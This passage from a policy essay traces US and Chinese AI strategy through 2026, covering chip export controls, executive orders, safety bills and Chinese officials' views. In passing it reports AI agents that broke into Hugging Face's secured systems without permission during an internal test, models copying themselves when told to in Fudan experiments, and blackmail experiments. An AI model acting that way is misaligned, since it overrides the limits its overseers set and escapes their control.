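But a rival has to notice the attempt in time. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a breakthrough in training methods might not be visible from outside a data centre. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made this one of their main objections in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). They also doubted that sabotage would stop a determined country for long, because the country could repair the damage, spread the work over many sites or keep copies of its model elsewhere. Nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes a bid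 for domination, so a government could attack too early or wait too long, and the two might be only a few weeks apart if AI were improving itself quickly.

Escalation is the most serious problem. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but MAIM requires a country to strike first against a rival that may have nuclear weapons and may believe it is doing ordinary research. The threat might still encourage restraint if both sides understood the limits and could inspect each other's projects, but without those conditions it could turn a commercial race into a war.

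MAIM also conflicts with Anthropic's favourable scenario, in which America's overwhelming advantage deters aggression. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, a growing American lead gives China a stronger reason to attack the data centres that produce it. The danger would be greatest if Beijing thought that lead was about to become permanent.

### What governments expect superintelligence to do

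*Three Main Views on the Future of AI* (Alex Amadori and colleagues, 2025) sorts the strategic doctrines behind these disagreements into three groups, based on their predictions about advanced AI. In the dominance doctrine, the first country to build a sufficiently advanced system gains a decisive advantage over the rest. In the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence no matter who builds it. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over a large share of human work but doesn't overturn the international order or end civilisation.

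A government has a reason to race if it expects dominance, and a reason to seek a ban if it expects extinction. If it expects replacement, it will care more about putting AI to use, protecting workers and preventing misuse. In the two-country game, the prize is very large under the dominance doctrine and the disaster is very severe under the extinction doctrine. Both are smaller under the replacement doctrine.

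People often hold a mixture of these views. Amodei fears both that an autocracy will use AI to dominate and that people will lose control of it, so he wants a lead over China and a slower pace at the same time. These aims are consistent but difficult to explain to a rival. Chinese officials who expect dominance will see the chip controls as an attempt to subdue China, and those who expect replacement may think talk of extinction is a cover for protecting American business. An American offer to slow down would therefore be more convincing if it included limits on American companies that China could check for itself.

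## How has the debate shaped American strategy?

The American government acted on its rivalry with China before it acted on the dangers of AI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that being a generation or two ahead was no longer enough in some technologies, and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

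The Commerce Department's October 2022 export rule covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, because training a large model takes thousands of them working together. It also covered the equipment for making such chips. The department's main reasons were China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, not the risk of people losing control of AI. Nvidia responded by selling China a version of its A100 chip with slower connections, and the department restricted that version too a year later.

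### Biden's order and its repeal

Fear of AI itself influenced American strategy most through Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, issued five months after the heads of the leading laboratories signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly five times outside estimates for GPT-4, and to share the results of their safety tests. But it gave officials no power to stop a release, so a company could have released a model even after reporting alarming results. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs.

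Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In February Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Trump did not issue a fuller order on AI oversight until June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026).

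In *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration called for faster permits for data centres, more exports of American AI to friendly countries, and fewer regulations. Trump signed three accompanying orders, on data centres, exports and what he called "woke" AI, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) reported. The plan also recommended testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, screening DNA orders, and funding research on how to control AI systems. Worries about catastrophe therefore survived the change of president where officials could treat them as national security, mostly through measures that cost AI companies little.

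### Attempts to override state laws

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so states have written their own. A 2025 California law, written by state senator Scott Wiener, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. AI companies and their allies argue that fifty sets of rules would slow the industry.

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed it, but 17 Republican governors objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump renewed the push that November, writing that China could "easily catch" the United States unless a single federal standard replaced the state rules.

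He then tried to do it without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress had not passed a national standard by the end of November.

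Legal pressure may still have led Colorado to weaken its AI law. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and the governor signed a replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

Competition with China is a poor reason for most of the campaign to override state AI laws. A frontier company can publish a safety plan without delaying its next model by months, and state rules on deepfakes or fraud hardly affect training. The economic case is also uncertain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use.

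### Should America sell chips to China?

Jensen Huang argues that selling Nvidia's chips to China will keep Chinese developers dependent on an American company and help pay for its research. Programmers around the world write AI software for these chips with Nvidia's CUDA platform, and moving that software to another company's chips takes time and money. If Washington bans the sales, he argues, Chinese rivals such as Huawei will gain a protected home market and the money to improve their own chips, which they can later sell abroad. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. In September 2026 The Tribune reported his view that strict controls were partly responsible for China narrowing the technological gap.

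Dario Amodei argued for restricting chip exports to China in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Chinese companies have talented engineers and can read the same research as American ones, but they cannot make or buy enough advanced chips. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all people would take millions of chips, and that China's ability to keep up would depend largely on whether it got them. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

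Much of this dispute depends on how soon AI will have its greatest effect. If a few years of rapid progress decide the contest, as Amodei fears, chips sold today could help China when it matters most, and keeping Chinese programmers on CUDA until 2035 would do little to offset that. If AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a lasting hold on the Chinese market becomes more valuable relative to a few months of extra computing power.

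Another problem with Huang's argument is that China has to be willing to depend on Nvidia's chips. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, because they feared Washington might cut off the supply. Huawei also can't fill every order that Nvidia loses, because a shortage of chipmaking equipment limits its output. Both men's companies have money at stake.

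#### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits of the 2023 rule. The Trump administration effectively banned its sale to China in April 2025, then reversed itself in July after Huang met the president. In August it agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal with a version of Huang's argument, saying he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

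Allowing sales of the H200 is a much bigger concession, because it does six to seven times as many calculations a second as the H20. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, a payment he called a tariff. A rule the next month let officials consider each application separately. Officials kept the ban on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips.

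By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to licensing records described by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. If Tencent's chips were all H200s and ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform

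150,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

At that rate they would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order in about 19 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China, so the approvals have added far less to China's computing power than they could have.

The chip sales are the clearest test of how strongly the administration believes its own argument about the race with China. If the race is a reason to reject a slowdown at home, it is equally a reason to keep powerful chips from China. Trump rejected a slowdown but relaxed the limits on chip sales. He may have been persuaded that dependence on American chips would weaken China in the long run, but that doesn't explain why the American Treasury took a quarter of the price, and the payment doesn't make the chips any less useful to the Chinese armed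 forces.

### How Washington answered the warnings of 2026

In June 2026 foreign nationals temporarily lost access to Anthropic's strongest models. The Korea Times cites a temporary ban on one of the company's more advanced models and a Pentagon attempt to label its models a security risk as signs of Anthropic's poor relations with the administration. Restricting access by nationality may keep a model from foreign spies or criminals, but it doesn't stop Americans from misusing the model or help Anthropic control it.

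In September the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown forced politicians to respond to a different fear, that AI might not obey the people who build it. A group of Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards. He answered on 13 September that the country "will lose the race to China" if it rushed rules into law, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Cruz had said the week before that if there were going to be killer robots, he would prefer "American killer robots" to Chinese ones. His remark doesn't address Coxon and Amodei's worry, because it assumes the robots would obey whoever builds them.

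Trump's position shifted within a day. On 13 September, Duster (2026) reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* that Trump was not against some guardrails. The next day, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Vance gave a more careful reason for doubt, telling reporters that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him like a Trojan horse (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

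#### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

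Biden had obtained similar promises from seven companies in July 2023, including testing by outsiders before release. An auditor with full access could still learn a good deal, as METR did at Anthropic. However, a company that ignored the auditor would risk bad publicity and the president's anger rather than a fine. That anger can hurt a government contractor, but it depends on what the president cares about.

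On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Clayton is to draw up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI). Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* called this remit a fine starting place. On 5 November the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Like the June restriction, the task force is meant to keep a beneficial technology from people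 who would misuse it.

#### "I don't mind guardrails"

In a November interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, Trump said that he didn't mind guardrails and was open to working on them with Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress. He added that regulation must not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). In fact, China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023.

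The remark was softer than his September post but hardly a change of mind, since he had said much the same on 13 September. Later in November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it", according to VOA. By early December he had not named any guardrail that he would sign into law.

### The Nvidia scandal and the defence bill

Congress had tried to tighten controls on chip sales before. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American customers buy AI chips before companies could offer them to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act with the White House's support, and that negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill. By mid-July 2026 Banks had put a stricter measure, the AI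 Overwatch Act, into the Senate's version of the next defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

American officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips, helped smuggle some of them to China.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*). He also conceded that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). The senators blamed officials too. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government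 had let Nvidia profit at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

Shortly before that hearing began, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip measures to the defence bill:

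- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit China's remote use of them. (Lau and colleagues had described an earlier text as a permanent ban.) It would also give Congress a larger part in reviewing changes to the export rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sold abroad.
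- The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to sell China less chipmaking equipment, and apply American controls to their companies if talks failed.

Neither house had passed the final bill when Eastland reported this, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Trump would find a veto awkward. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that the president wants the bill's military spending, including money for the war with Iran.

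These measures predated the scandal, as the Overwatch Act was in the Senate's bill three months earlier. But in 2025 Nvidia had won at the last stage, when House and Senate negotiators settle the final text, and this time it lost at that stage. On 30 November Nvidia also said it would require some foreign customers to use software that tracks its chips, although an industry group it belongs to had called such tracking untested and perhaps infeasible.

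The Overwatch Act would change less than the senators suggest. Trump already says that China should not have Blackwell chips, and under the bill as Eastland describes it, officials could keep licensing the H200. The bill would mainly affect sales by making it harder for this president or the next to reverse the position on Blackwell chips. The tracking and equipment measures would change more, because they address smuggling and China's ability to make its own chips.

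### AI money in the midterm elections

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports light federal regulation. Public First, funded by Amodei and others, supports stricter rules.

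| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which noted that two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. In a contested Democratic primary in New York, it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. He lost despite $15 million in support from Public First. But in November, Leading the Future's network spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, and she lost in one of the safest Republican states. Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a House seat with Public First's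 help.

Industry money became a liability during the campaign. Sledge (2026) described in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* how a backlash in both parties made AI super PACs change tactics. Brockman backed out of donating a further $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cited the New York Times. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks mostly stayed out of the general election, while Democrats in Texas and Ohio won by campaigning against data centres.

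In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined the two, some of those voters may have been angry about electricity bills and had no opinion about superintelligence. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, but those decisions were partly about land, water and power. The new majorities therefore have a strong mandate to confront AI companies, but it is much less certain that they have one to prevent a loss of control over AI.

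### Bills on AI safety

The most developed safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the order Trump revoked, to report incidents and submit to independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power would help only if officials recognised the danger in time, which OpenAI itself failed to do in July.

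The bill's sponsors disagree over state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft would have blocked some state rules for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about advanced AI. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. She also wants companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes.

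The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence goes much further, partly because of how it defines the term. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include a system's ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Current models already do the first, and OpenAI's agents did the second in July. Depending on how many criteria a model has to meet, the ban could apply to systems that few people would call superintelligent.

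| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip controls of 2022 | In force, with many changes |
| Licences for the H200 | Still possible case by case; Nvidia has halted shipments |
| Order against state AI laws | In force, but Congress has not backed it with a law |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary |
| Three chip measures | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| FRONTIER Act | In the House, under revision |
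| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both houses |

### Whose arguments prevailed

Arguments about catastrophe have changed what the government asks companies to report and what companies promise, but they have not yet produced a federal law that would stop a dangerous model. Fear of China has been much more effective. At times it has prevailed over a powerful industry, as when Nvidia lost a large market to the 2022 export controls. But it too gave way when Nvidia had influence with the president, and Congress took the lead again only after a spy scandal and an election.

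Interests don't explain everything. Johnson opposed hasty safety rules in September and supported chip limits in November, which is consistent if he sincerely wants the largest possible lead. Amodei's company could also have spent its founder's political money to seek weaker rules. But safety measures usually remained voluntary when neither national security concerns nor public anger supported them.

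Alliances on these questions often cross party lines. Banks and Warren agree on little except keeping chips from China. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking the agents carry out. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both attended the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican lead a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members.

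Conservatives who distrust AI companies disagree about what to do. Hawley would let injured people sue the companies, while Vance suspects that the companies themselves want regulation. Others want to protect the states' power to pass their own laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has his own AI safety bill, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but rejected the three-year block on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Democrats are also divided. Public First helped an incumbent in North Carolina defeat a progressive challenger, and Leading the Future supported both Democrats and Republicans.

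These alliances will matter from January 2027, when Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a safety bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. A bill like Hawley's could plausibly win four Republican senators, but getting 11 to defy a president of their own party would probably take another incident as alarming as the one in July.

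## How is the question argued in China, and what strategy has followed?

Americans who argue for racing assume that China's leaders want superintelligence and would keep pursuing it if the United States slowed down. The Chinese leaders' public statements support only part of this. They want China to lead in AI, and they have rejected American calls for a slower pace. But they talk far more about using AI in factories and hospitals than about building AI smarter than people. In the summer of 2026, they also began to warn openly about losing control of AI.

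### What China's leaders have said

Chinese policy addressed the dangers of AI before that summer. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang said the world urgently needed a consensus on weighing AI's development against its security risks. The government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. One of the plan's 13 points is mainly about safety and calls for risk assessments, a system for testing models and more research on making AI explainable. Most of the others are about spreading AI, for example through better data, open-source software and help for poorer countries.

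Li used stronger language on 24 June 2026, telling a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian that people could not ignore "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to AFP's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). CBS News attributed a June warning about loss of control to President Xi Jinping, but it probably meant Li's speech. On 8 July, Xi told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". In *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China said it thought his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

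Xi gave his fullest public account of his views on AI on 17 July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English version, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a "rare, historic opportunity". He said that AI must always stay under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but did not say how any of them would work. In the same passage he objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which fits American chip controls well.

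A Chinese leader's prepared text is carefully drafted, so a new phrase in it usually means more than an American president's remark to reporters. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of the speech among China specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that Xi had not previously been known to speak of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. She was less sure what he meant. In Chinese policy "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she saw no clear sign that the leadership worried about misalignment. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before had used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power. This idea is closer to the fear of gradual disempowerment than of a hostile superintelligence.

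But at least some Chinese officials already knew the takeover argument. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from the national committee on cybersecurity standards, listed the possibility that future AI might gather resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The framework is guidance, not law, and this possibility is one item in a long list.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on AI on the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, just as Amodei called for a slowdown. Chen described six main risks, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). The most serious, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes and bots against the Communist Party's rule. He also named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's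 GPT-5.5 Cyber as grave risks to China's critical computer systems, AFP reported, but did not mention extinction or the speed of development.

China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei on 14 September. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance," according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Guo was responding to Amodei's description of China, though news reports treated his words as a rejection of the slowdown. Amodei had used the same essay to ask Washington both to slow AI down and to keep China behind, so China's rejection of the two together is only weak evidence of how it would answer an offer to slow both countries equally. However, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing sees the idea of slowing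 down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

In September 2026, neither the Chinese nor the American government wanted to slow down on AI, and officials in each country tended to see the danger in the other. Ted Cruz preferred American killer robots to Chinese ones. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reported a warning from China's Defence Ministry that the American military's use of AI could make *The Terminator* come true. The clearest difference was between the two presidents, as Xi treated loss of control as a real problem in a major speech, while Trump called the warnings a conspiracy.

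### Scientists, companies and commentators

Chinese scientists who fear an AI catastrophe often sign the same documents as Western ones. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines", including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, participants warned that groups with little technical skill might acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a page from the institute Zhang founded. Yao and Zhang also signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it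 is safe.

Yi Zeng, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction. In a paper he gave to CBS News in September 2026, he wrote that this danger was "growing by the day".

These are famous people, and nobody knows how many Chinese researchers agree with them. The best direct comparison is old, from the first AI Impacts survey in 2016. Researchers who had taken their first degree in China gave a median estimate of 28 years until machines would do every task better than people, while those with American degrees gave 76. That is some evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers find AGI far-fetched, but it doesn't show whether they think it is dangerous. Public statements are also a poor guide, because a Chinese scientist who told the government to halt a national priority would be taking a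 bigger personal risk than Coxon took.

Chinese laboratories publish safety research. The best known is the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Wang described to CBS News as "highly reputable". Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of severe risk. A "yellow line" marked the point where a danger needed closer attention, and a "red line" the point where it became intolerable. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. None reached it for cyberattacks, but that result now looks outdated, since the complaint in Chen's essay 14 months later was about exactly this ability.

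Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested one of the red lines in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024). They gave two open-weight models the tools to run commands on a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. This shows that the models could copy themselves when told to, but not that they would do so unasked or could get out of a guarded data centre. A similar objection applies to the American blackmail experiments. By July 2026, another Fudan group, led by Yang Qingfeng, had published a report on risk and ethics in the "age of superintelligence", with advisers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

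China also has technical sceptics. Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts, much as LeCun does, that large language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He still supports the goal, and in 2023 he urged China to give AGI the same priority it once gave to "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite.

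Some leading Chinese companies openly want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was his company's destination, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and said the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Their ambitions resemble those of Altman and Amodei, but neither Liang nor Wu is known for warning that his own product might kill everyone. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but few had published test results a year later, as Anthropic's *2028* pointed out.

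Many Chinese commentators think American warnings about AI are really about who controls the industry. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The criticism has some basis, because Amodei did ask for the chip restrictions to stay and for democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. However, a plot to protect American companies can't explain why Yao and Zeng share many of Anthropic's fears, since they gain nothing from its success.

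In *China's AI Strategy*, a translation of his essay, the international relations scholar Di Dongsheng likens the American pursuit of the "singularity" to a quest for divine enlightenment, made more urgent by the fear that China will get there first. He expects the investment bubble to burst, as it did for internet companies in 2000, and thinks China's concentration on useful, specialised systems will pay better. But he also expects AI to put many people out of work and deepen social conflict, in China too. Arcesati, who introduced the translation, added that Xi's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems is "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence.

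### The strategy in practice

China's main AI policy is "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the whole economy. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It set no target for AGI. At the 2026 conference, officials called AI "a key variable to drive high-quality economic growth", according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

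Official figures show AI use in China growing very fast. State media say that Chinese users consumed a thousand times as many tokens (the small pieces of text in which companies measure AI use) each day as they had two years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country*. That means use doubled about every ten weeks. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* gives an adoption rate above 80% in major industries, but such a rate can count a factory with one chatbot in its accounts office the same as one that has rebuilt its production line around AI. These figures are good evidence of the government's priorities but weaker evidence that AI has made Chinese firms more productive.

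#### Open-weight models

Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, partly because this suits a country with fewer chips. Foreign firms run the downloaded models on their own computers, so the developers can win users abroad without building data centres for them. Di compares the approach to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". China would first win over developing countries with cheap open models, backed by subsidies and diplomatic pressure, and leave the richest markets for later. The day before Xi's speech, state television asked the Foreign Ministry about The Economist's claim that Chinese open-source AI is a trap (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*).

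Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China gave two reasons in DigiChina's forum why the open-source policy may not last: companies need more revenue as training gets more expensive, and more capable models are more dangerous to release. She took Xi's speech as a sign that China was not ready to give up open source yet, but expected stricter testing before release. Xi asked for both open source and permanent human control in that speech. These aims conflict because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can switch off one that runs on its own servers.

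#### Domestic chips

Xi has called for self-reliance in technology for years, and repeated the call in a speech to scientists that Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) summarises. By August 2026 Beijing was trying to control every stage of its AI supply chain, including the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, according to Semafor's *China's annual summer retreat signals its AI ambitions* (2026). American export controls gave this effort much of its urgency, though Chinese leaders wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022.

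Progress is hard to judge from announcements. In September 2025 Huawei promised a cluster of more than 520,000 new AI chips. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* dismissed the plan because advanced chips need fast memory that Chinese factories could barely make. Analysts expected the main Chinese supplier to make enough of this memory in 2026 for at most 300,000 of Huawei's existing chips. Huawei showed its Atlas 950 system at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, so the product exists, but one machine on display doesn't show that Huawei can make them in large numbers.

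#### Binding rules

China regulates AI services more strictly than the American government does, but mostly to guard against different dangers. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must make sure its output upholds "core socialist values" and doesn't threaten the state. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

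Rules for human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to have a person take over when a user talked about suicide. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some customised human-like agents as the deadline approached. American companies face lawsuits over similar harms but are not subject to a comparable federal law.

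China's generative AI rules leave a large gap in protection against loss of control. They cover services for the public and exempt models that a company develops without offering them to anyone. A Chinese company could therefore run an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without first submitting the model for assessment. The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's proposals would extend oversight to work inside the laboratory, but neither is law. China has stronger rules than the United States on what a chatbot may say to the public, but neither country has a national rule that would reliably catch a dangerous model before its developer starts using it.

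### Is Beijing racing for superintelligence?

Chinese companies that say they want superintelligence are presumably trying to build it, but that does not mean the state is racing to do so. If it were, one would expect the government to direct money, chips and researchers towards a superhuman system as fast as possible, even if that left less for ordinary uses of AI.

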